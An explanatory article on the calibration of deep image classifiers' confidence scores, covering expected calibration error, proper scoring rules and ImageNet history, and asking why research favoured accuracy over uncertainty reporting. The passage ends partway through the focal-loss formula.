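# Uncertainty Reporting in Deep Image Classifiers: Why It Is Still Disputed and Why Accuracy Came First

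## What an image classifier's confidence is supposed to mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "wolf" and "fox", or "benign" and "malignant". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in those layers, based on images that people have labelled. The network usually outputs a label and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1. The natural reading of a confidence of 0.9 is that the label has a nine in ten chance of being right, and people who build larger systems around a classifier would like to use it that way. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnosis network that should pass control to a human doctor when its confidence is low. Whether the confidence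 matches the chance of being right is a separate question from how often the label is right.

### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of an image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. For a photograph of a dog, a network with three classes might compute logits of 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for fox. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. It then divides each result by their sum, 11.11, to get 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for wolf and 0.09 for fox. The classifier returns the label "dog" with confidence 0.67.

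Softmax guarantees that the three numbers are positive and sum to one, but not that "dog" is the right answer for 67% of such photographs. If the logits were twice as large (4, 2 and 0), the label would stay the same and the confidence would rise to 0.87. So two networks can agree on every label, and therefore have the same accuracy, while their confidences differ widely. The network also has no output for "none of these", so given a photograph of a teapot, it would still divide a total of one among dog, wolf and fox, and the largest share would be at least a third.

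### Calibration

The idea that a stated probability should match a frequency is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces it to weather forecasting and reproduces a 1920 table comparing 123 rain forecasts with what happened. On 15 occasions the forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low.

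For a classifier, the usual definition concerns only the label it returns:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. The classifier is overconfident at that level if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. A single image isn't enough to judge this, because one answer is either right or wrong. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a confidence of 0.7, which differs from the outcome by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Yet ten such answers are perfectly calibrated as a set if seven are right.

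This definition pools all labels, which can hide differences in accuracy between them. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" and "wolf" equally often at 0.8 confidence, and is right on 90% of those "dog" answers but only 70% of the "wolf" answers. The average is 80%, so the definition still holds. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes requiring accuracy to match confidence separately for each combination of label and confidence.

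A stricter definition covers the whole list of probabilities, or probability vector. Among all images that receive the same vector, each class must occur with the frequency given in the vector. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, illustrate why this can matter with two possible outputs for one road image. Both give "no creature" a probability of 0.9, but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". An evaluation based only on the top label does not distinguish between the two outputs, although a self-driving car might need to act differently on them.

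The same paper gives a small counterexample in which the weaker definition holds and the stricter one fails. A three-class classifier outputs six different probability vectors equally often. The top probability is always 0.6, and across all six vectors the top label is right 60% of the time. But when the classifier outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), and when it outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). These errors cancel in the average, and even an intermediate standard that checks each class's probability separately does not reveal them. Most published work still uses the top-label definition, partly because with many classes, too few test images have similar vectors to estimate the frequencies well.

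### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Two images rarely receive exactly the same confidence, even for the top label alone, so researchers sort test images into bins of similar confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap may involve very few of them.

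The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the images:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n is the number of test images, n_m is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and its confidences take only three values.

| Confidence | Images | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
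|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 0.78 | | **0.055** |

The accuracy is 0.78 and the ECE is 0.055. The classifier is overconfident at the two higher confidence levels, while at the lowest its confidence matches its accuracy. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, overconfidence in one bin cannot offset underconfidence in another, though the two can still cancel within a bin. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will usually score slightly above zero on a finite test set.

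### Why calibration is not enough

A second classifier gives the same 1,000 labels but reports a confidence of 0.78 for every one, instead of three different values. All its answers fall into one bin, and 78% of them are right, so its ECE is zero.

Suppose a hospital has time to check 200 of the 1,000 answers by hand. With the first classifier, it would check the 200 images at confidence 0.60 and find 80 of the 220 errors. The second classifier's confidence gives no basis for choosing between images, so the hospital would check a random 200 and find about 44 errors. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) describes an even less informative system that is also perfectly calibrated. It ignores the image and always reports how common each class is.

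The constant number lacks ranking, the ability to place right answers above wrong ones. Ranking can also exist without calibration. If the first classifier's confidences were halved, to 0.475, 0.40 and 0.30, the hospital would still choose the same 200 images, but the ECE would rise to about 0.36. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) treats calibration and ranking as independent requirements.

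Some scores respond to both. A scoring rule gives a penalty to a stated probability once the true answer is known, and it is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when one states the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. Two strictly proper rules dominate the field:

- The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the photograph above it is about 0.4 if the animal is a dog and about 1.4 if it is a wolf. A probability of zero for the true class makes it infinite. Under the name cross-entropy, this is also the usual quantity that training minimises.
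- The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which counts 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. One adds the squares over the classes and averages over the images.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the error rate for two classes as a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule. A prediction counts as correct whether the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the error rate offers no incentive to get the probability itself right.

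The Brier score can separate the two classifiers of the example if one applies it to the simple question of whether the label is right. The first scores 0.160 and the second 0.172, and lower is better, so the classifier with the worse ECE wins. (NLL gives the same order, 0.50 against 0.53.) A formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = Σ (n_m / n) × (confidence_m − accuracy_m)² + Σ (n_m / n) × accuracy_m × (1 − accuracy_m)

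The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, the refinement term, is small when the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so that each group's accuracy is near 0 or 1. The first classifier has a miscalibration of 0.004 and a refinement term of 0.156, while the constant classifier has 0 and 0.172. Changing the first classifier's confidences from 0.95 to 0.90 and from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove its miscalibration without changing its refinement term.

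Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should be used only to diagnose a system during development, and that systems should be compared only by proper scoring rules. Vaicenavicius and colleagues had already objected that these scores do not measure calibration directly, and that different proper rules can rank the same models differently. Ferrer and Ramos have the stronger argument for choosing between the two classifiers here. But a doctor who sees "0.95" printed beside a label reads it as a 95% chance that the label is correct, and she could not learn from a Brier score of 0.160 that the figure should be 0.90.

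### Where the uncertainty comes from

A middling confidence can have different causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image or its label. For example, experts might split between dog and wolf over a photograph of a grey animal taken at dusk and half hidden by grass. More training photographs would not settle which animal it shows, but a second photograph from closer up might. For this reason, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only as long as the problem stays as posed.

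Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned. *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (2025) gives the example of a dog-or-wolf classifier shown an Arctic wolf that looks quite different from the wolves in its training data. The classifier may be uncertain even if the picture is clear. Training on similar animals improves its predictions and reduces the uncertainty.

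The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. A coin toss usually counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) takes this to mean that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the problem. A single softmax confidence does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, and researchers dispute whether any method can separate the two in practice.

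Distribution shift occurs when the images a classifier receives in use differ from those used to train it and adjust its confidence. It is a change in the images, not a kind of uncertainty. For example, a chest X-ray from a new hospital's scanner may show the same disease with a different contrast. The correct class is still one of the classifier's options. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish this from the case where none of the classes fits, as when a classifier for apes and bears receives a picture of a house number. Shift can affect calibration because calibration is always relative to some population of images. A confidence of 0.8 that matched the observed frequency at one hospital may not match it at the next.

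### What users need the number for

The standard example is passing uncertain scans to a doctor, which in its simplest form only requires ranking scans by confidence. If a clinic can review 20% of its scans, it can find the confidence score below which 20% of a labelled set falls and refer every scan that scores lower. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this procedure does not require calibrated values.

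A classifier's probabilities need to be accurate when the cut-off is based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a missed case, the policy that minimizes expected harm is to raise the alarm only when the probability of disease exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8, as Silva Filho and colleagues derive. This rule assumes that 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 have the disease. Good ranking does not guarantee this, and *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) warns that a model can separate malignant from benign cases well while its probabilities fail to match the observed rate of malignancy.

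Other decisions need the whole vector of class probabilities. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) works through a breast scan with invented figures. The model assigns 0.70 to "probably benign", a category whose cancer risk should not exceed about 2%, and 0.30 to a more suspicious one. If cancer is present in 1% of the first category and 6% of the second, the patient's risk is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.06, or 2.5%. The top label alone would suggest 1%. The correct probabilities also depend on who comes to the clinic. If the model was trained on a population where the two categories occur 90 to 10, and the clinic sees them 60 to 40, the same scan should receive 0.28 and 0.72, which makes the more suspicious category the top label.

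Detecting images that belong to no known class and measuring an image's ambiguity are separate tasks from predicting whether the classifier's answer is right. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of methods on such tasks using ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. These specialised tasks proved harder than predicting correctness, and the best method depended on the task.

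## Why research on image classifiers rewarded accuracy

The field's usual measure of accuracy also comes from ImageNet. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, in which teams trained programs on more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each program then labelled a separate set of photographs whose correct labels the organisers withheld. The score did not depend on how confident a program was in its answers.

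### How the challenge scored an entry

Labelling every object in over a million photographs would have cost too much, so each photograph had one correct label even if it showed several things. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a picture with the label "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program that answered "apple" would have named something that was really there. The organisers therefore let each program list up to five labels, and counted an error only if the correct label was missing from the list. The top-5 error is the share of test images with such an error:

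top-5 error = (1/N) Σ min_j d_ij

Here N is the number of test images, and d_ij is 0 if the j-th label for image i is correct and 1 otherwise. The minimum over the five labels is 0 if any of them is correct.

Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a strawberry. One ranks "strawberry" first with a probability of 0.60, while the other gives "apple" 0.95 and ranks "strawberry" fifth with 0.005. Both have zero top-5 error on this photograph, although their negative log-likelihoods (NLL) are 0.5 and 5.3. If a network left "strawberry" out of its five labels, it would receive the same penalty whether it gave its first label a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

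At first the organisers also used two other measures. Top-1 error is based only on the first label, and hierarchical error penalises confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, the simplest. This was a sensible way to choose among the three, but they all ignore the probabilities, so their agreement could not have revealed a difference in calibration.

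Entrants in the 2012 ImageNet contest had to list labels in descending order of confidence, without giving numerical values (ImageNet, 2012). A side task on dog breeds did require numerical confidences, which the organisers used to draw a precision–recall curve. For every possible confidence cut-off, this curve shows what share of the accepted dogs belong to the breed and what share of the breed's dogs the program finds. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so the task rewarded ranking and not calibration.

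The neural networks in the contest computed probabilities, and training usually minimised their NLL. But researchers measured progress by the error rate, as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate such models, credits the contest with popularising top-1 and top-5 accuracy, and points to its fixed division of the images and its public leaderboard.

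### How the error fell

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features, linear classifier |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features, linear classifier |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Deeper network with parallel filters |
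| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Six residual networks, combined |

AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, beat the 2012 runner-up by almost ten percentage points. It is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each position matches each filter. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complex patterns. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers (parameters). Its training used dropout, which switches off random units in the network at each step so that it does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

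Most entrants switched to convolutional networks the next year, and depth became the main thing they varied. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) introduced the VGG networks, which had up to 19 layers of adjustable weights and came second that year with an error of 7.3%. GoogLeNet, the winner, applied filters of several sizes side by side and joined their outputs. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that extra layers that shrink the data let GoogLeNet grow deeper and wider without much more computation.

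Very deep networks were hard to train, and two further additions helped. Batch normalization takes the values that a unit produces over a small batch of training images, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

This keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range. A residual connection adds a block's input x to the block's output F(x), so that the next block receives x + F(x). If a block has nothing useful to add, it can learn an F close to zero and pass its input on. Course notes in 1cademy's *ImageNet Classification Results and Benchmarks* show what this made possible. Under one evaluation procedure, the top-5 error of residual networks fell from 6.71% with 50 layers to 6.05% with 101 and 5.71% with 152. (Guo and colleagues later associated depth and batch normalization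 with worse calibration.)

The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, doesn't use most of this machinery. It cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and the weights depend on the patches' content. A single layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of a photograph, which a small sliding filter can't do. By this time researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy. The original vision transformer reached about 88.5%, and CoCa, another Google model, reached 91.0% in 2022. Google first trained both on image collections far larger than ImageNet, so their gains over earlier networks came partly from the extra data.

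### An older question

Researchers were asking how to interpret a network's outputs as probabilities long before this contest. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun (1990) pointed out that the outputs of a typical classification network of the time did not have to be positive or sum to one. They proposed a way to turn these outputs into probabilities that also accounted for the range of outputs consistent with the training data.

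MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier should average its predictions over all plausible settings of its parameters. For two classes, he approximated this average by dividing the logit by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance in the logit due to uncertain parameters. A logit of 2 normally gives a probability of 0.88, but with a variance of 4 it gives 0.78, because the training data leave the logit uncertain. Since this method had been published by 1992, the field's focus on accuracy can't be explained by nobody having thought of an alternative.

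### One accuracy figure and many uncertainty scores

A common explanation is that researchers agree on how to measure accuracy. Everyone reads a one-point gain in top-1 accuracy the same way, whereas a team that improves calibration first has to choose a metric. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that the choice of metrics varies greatly between papers on calibration and is never exhaustive. Ranking classifiers by expected calibration error (ECE) alone would not work, because a classifier that reports the same confidence for every image can score zero, the best possible result.

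Researchers disagree about what the terms mean. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) found several meanings of "uncertainty calibration". Some researchers use it for ordinary calibration of the model's confidence, and others apply it to separate estimates of uncertainty. One group calls a model well calibrated if its ECE and its uncertainty both rise as the group corrupts the data more, so it treats a growing calibration error as a good sign. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight training methods for image classifiers using six uncertainty measures and seven metrics. Researchers are still proposing new scores, including the "calibrated size ratio" in *Beyond ECE* (2026).

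This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Brier score dates from 1950, and contest organisers could have ranked entries by NLL, which most of the networks were already trained to minimise. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) repeats a familiar objection to accuracy: if 95% of cases belong to one class, a program that always names that class is 95% accurate. The objection has little force on ImageNet, which spreads its test images evenly over the classes, but it applies to many other benchmarks, and researchers kept using accuracy on those too.

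Blagec and colleagues counted how often each metric was reported for 2,298 benchmark datasets, which covered language and other tasks as well as images. Their data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected published scores into leaderboards. Accuracy appeared for 38% of the datasets, more than twice the share of precision, the next most common metric. In 83.1% of those cases, accuracy was the only main metric. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers consider one of the most informative scores for unbalanced classes, appeared for none of the datasets, even though it uses only labels, not confidence. Some of the neglect of uncertainty scores may therefore come from a reluctance to leave an established measure, which would affect any new metric.

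### Leaderboards and reviewers

Another explanation is that researchers need publications, and beating the best earlier result is a recognised way to get one. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes comparisons on public datasets as both driving and measuring technical progress. The ImageNet contest grew quickly after AlexNet's win. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 teams submitted 123 entries in 2014.

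In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed evidence on what researchers value. They read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and marked everything presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Generalization often meant good performance on several datasets or tasks.

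Birhane and colleagues also found that the papers consistently measured performance as average correctness over individual predictions, weighted equally, without discussing the choice. They add that some reviewers consider a "state-of-the-art" result, meaning a better score than any earlier system, a noteworthy or even necessary contribution. The sample covers machine learning in general. Annotators agreed only moderately on which values an individual paper expressed, but much better on which values were most common overall.

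A newer and much larger count supports the same conclusion for computer vision. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) applied word lists for ten values to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. However, none of the ten categories was calibration or uncertainty, so the study can't show how rare promises such as "more reliable confidence" were.

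Neither study establishes that these values caused the neglect of uncertainty. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that the emphasis on performance influences later research and draws the field further towards performance. It builds on *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), which uses deep learning as a case study of how values shape a discipline. Both papers support their claims with argument and examples.

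Pressure on reviewers may also favor accuracy. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the field's output doubles every two to three years and that reviewers have less attention for each paper. A hurried reviewer can compare one accuracy figure with last year's more easily than they can assess a reliability diagram and four calibration scores. This link to metrics is conjecture, because the paper studies how readable the writing is, not how reviewers treat metrics.

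### Computing cost and later correction

A deep ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as a single network, in both training and use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call ensembling perhaps the most common way to make a classifier more robust to shift "when the computational budget allows". A company that classifies millions of images a day may well lack the computing capacity for it.

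The need for extra computation is a weaker explanation of what researchers did. Clarifai won in 2013 by averaging several large networks, and the 2015 winner combined six residual networks. Teams were willing to run several networks when doing so lowered the error rate. Birhane and colleagues found a similar attitude in the papers they read. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued requiring few resources, and efficiency more often served as a way to scale up. The need for extra computation also can't explain why a paper leaves out calibration figures for a single network, because computing ECE or NLL from the outputs already used to measure accuracy takes seconds.

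Some researchers may instead have thought that confidence could be corrected after training. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, changes the confidence without changing any predicted label. If such a correction is good enough, one team can work on accuracy and leave whoever uses the network to correct its probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues found some support for this approach. After training 420 models on eight image tasks, they concluded that special training methods for calibration are unnecessary when the probabilities are corrected afterwards.

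That researchers reasoned this way is again conjecture, because none of these surveys asked them. The dates only partly support this explanation. Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017, two years after residual networks won ImageNet. Related corrections existed by 1999, but there is little sign that ImageNet entrants had them in mind. The belief that confidence scores could be corrected later more likely helped sustain the emphasis on accuracy than started it.

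### Many papers, less reporting

Researchers still studied uncertainty. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite a count of more than 2,500 papers on uncertainty between 2010 and 2020, though these come from many fields. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a surge of work on calibrated networks after ECE was proposed in 2015. Roschewitz and colleagues call calibration "a prolific area of research".

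Belghazi and Lopez-Paz wrote that, after decades of effort, machine learning systems still lacked trustworthy estimates of their uncertainty, and they partly blamed unrealistic tests. Earlier studies used small datasets and imitated unknown classes by blurring familiar images or by adding a second dataset, such as images of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz instead divided ImageNet, using 266 classes for training and 266 visually dissimilar ones as the unknowns. If they are right, uncertainty research had produced many papers but had no common test like the one ImageNet provided for accuracy.

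The lag may then lie in adoption and reporting more than in the amount of research. The evidence for this is also indirect. Blagec and colleagues counted what people entered on leaderboards, where a paper with a calibration table in its appendix could appear with accuracy alone. A direct count would require reading the papers. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a plan to record every metric reported in each article it selects from 2022 to 2025, but does not carry it out. The planned search for classification papers also requires "accuracy", "sensitivity", "F1" or "AUC" in the title or abstract, so it would miss a paper that mentions only calibration there.

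Newer vision models make it less clear who should report calibration, because many developers now release an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, and leave the final classifier to the user. An encoder such as DINOv2 produces no class probabilities until somebody adds a last layer and trains it, so the developer has no single calibration figure to publish. Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College London measured calibration themselves by fine-tuning DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and other released encoders on their own tasks. The resulting classifiers were consistently better calibrated than ones trained from scratch. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often the developers of vision models publish their own calibration results.

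The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not clearly require suppliers to report uncertainty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and their instructions for use to declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics. Article 13 repeats the duty to state accuracy in the instructions, but neither article mentions calibration. The supplier of a high-risk chest X-ray classifier could therefore declare an accuracy of 94% and apparently satisfy the wording on accuracy without saying how often answers at 0.9 confidence are right. Article 13 also requires, where applicable, information that helps users interpret a system's output. A regulator could read this as covering the meaning of a confidence score, but the text is not explicit.

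## The view that accuracy gains made confidence worse

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically give well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks, as Guo and colleagues recount. When Guo and colleagues tested the much larger image classifiers of 2017, they found "with great surprise" that this no longer held. They linked these networks' poorer calibration to the same developments that had lowered the error rate: bigger networks, batch normalization and less regularization (measures that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely).

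### A small network and a large one

Their central comparison was between LeNet-5, a five-layer convolutional network from the 1990s, and ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers. They trained both on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, and tested them on 10,000.

| Network | Test error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 1.66 |
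| ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.50 |

The ResNet made far fewer mistakes than the other network, but its stated confidence was a much worse guide to how often it was right, averaging well above its accuracy. The ResNet still has the better NLL (last column), which reflects ranking as well as calibration, and would be the sensible choice of the two.

The contrast was smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the ECE was 3.02% for LeNet-5 and 4.60% for ResNet-110. A 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet had an ECE of 5.48%. On photographs of house numbers, a network with an error rate of 1.98% had an ECE of 0.44%, because a classifier that is nearly always right can be only slightly overconfident.

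LeNet-5 and ResNet-110 differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also varied one thing at a time. Adding layers to a residual network with 64 filters per layer substantially raised its ECE on CIFAR-100. Adding filters to a 14-layer residual network also raised ECE. Batch normalization made a six-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whether the learning rate (the size of each training step) was high or low.

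The remaining test concerned weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls a network's parameters towards zero at every training step. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as their predecessors. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. Their caution is justified even though they ran controlled tests, because a deeper network can also fit its training images more closely, and that closer fit, rather than depth itself, may make its confidence less reliable.

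### Why training keeps raising confidence

Training minimises NLL against targets of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Once the network ranks the true class first on every training image, its training error is zero, but its training loss can still fall. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 does not change the predicted labels, but it moves every confidence closer to 1, which always lowers the loss on these images.

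Suppose a two-class network gives the true label of each training image a probability of 0.9. Multiplying its logits by about 3.14 raises this to 0.999 and cuts the loss per image from 0.105 to 0.001. The same multiplication also affects new images, so on a misclassified test image whose true label had a probability of 0.1, that probability falls to 0.001 and the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9. The test error does not change, because the network still predicts the same class for every image.

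If this network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, it is perfectly calibrated at a confidence of 0.9. When its confidence rises to 0.999, it still classifies 90 correctly, so its ECE is about 0.10. Its average test NLL has risen from 0.33 to 0.69, while its training loss has fallen almost to zero. If the logits grew without limit, every confidence would approach 1 and the ECE would approach the error rate.

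For a simple kind of classifier, the logits do grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers with training data that a linear boundary can separate without error. They proved that after t steps of gradient descent, the standard method of lowering a loss in small steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

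Here ŵ is a fixed set of weights whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The training loss shrinks roughly as 1/t but never reaches zero. If ŵ misclassifies even one validation image, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t.

The proof extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer. However, a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 behaved in much the same way:

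| Passes through the training images | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the share of wrong labels fell by over a quarter. In the linear theory, both happen because the boundary slowly moves to a better position as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise using the error rate instead to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the label, but following it produces an overconfident network.

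Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate after 250 passes through the training data, test error and test NLL dropped immediately. Test NLL then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They describe this as overfitting to NLL without overfitting to the error rate, and see it as a concrete explanation of miscalibration.

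Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, traced the source of the extra loss. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and averaged the test NLL separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. After 150 epochs, the average over all test images rose markedly, but the average over correctly classified images kept falling. The misclassified images accounted for the entire rise, as in the worked example. The network was becoming more confident about both its wrong and right answers.

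Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping training earlier by keeping the version of the network with the lowest ECE on held-out images. Its test ECE improved, but its test error was significantly higher.

### Changing what the network trains towards

The other remedies alter the training loss so that extreme confidence no longer pays. Label smoothing does so by changing the targets. With K classes and a smoothing amount α, the target for each class becomes

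new target = (1 − α) × old target + α/K

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. A network matches these targets when the logit of the true class exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), about 4.5. Beyond that point a larger gap raises the loss, so training does not keep widening it.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing of 0.05 reduced the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.4%. Smoothing of 0.1 reduced the ECE of an Inception-v4 network on ImageNet from 7.1% to 3.5%. With smoothing of 0.1, accuracy stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet and rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100.

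The smoothed target doesn't depend on how often the classifier is right, though. A ten-class classifier that is always right and matches its targets exactly will report a confidence of 0.91, making it underconfident by nine percentage points. Guo and colleagues' house-number network was right on 98% of its test images and needed no correction. If it had reported 0.91 throughout, it would have been underconfident by seven points. The problem is smaller on harder images, because the network doesn't reach its target on all of them. Müller and colleagues observed that test images spread over the full range of confidences even when the training images of each class formed a tight cluster.

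Label smoothing has another drawback in distillation, where a small network, the student, trains on the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. These probabilities contain information about which wrong classes an image resembles. Smoothing removes much of that information by pushing all the wrong classes towards the same probability. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing had an error of 0.59%, compared with 0.67% for a teacher trained with ordinary labels and dropout. But its student had an error of 0.91%, compared with 0.74% for the other teacher's student.

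In 2017, Pereyra and colleagues proposed an entropy penalty, which leaves the targets unchanged and penalizes concentrated predictions. The entropy of a list of probabilities is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. It is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. The method subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss. In the two-class example, moving from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the NLL by 0.104 but also lowers the entropy by 0.317. With a multiplier of 0.5, the drop in entropy would add 0.159 to the loss, more than the 0.104 reduction in NLL, so training would discourage the move.

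Focal loss reduces the influence of images that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

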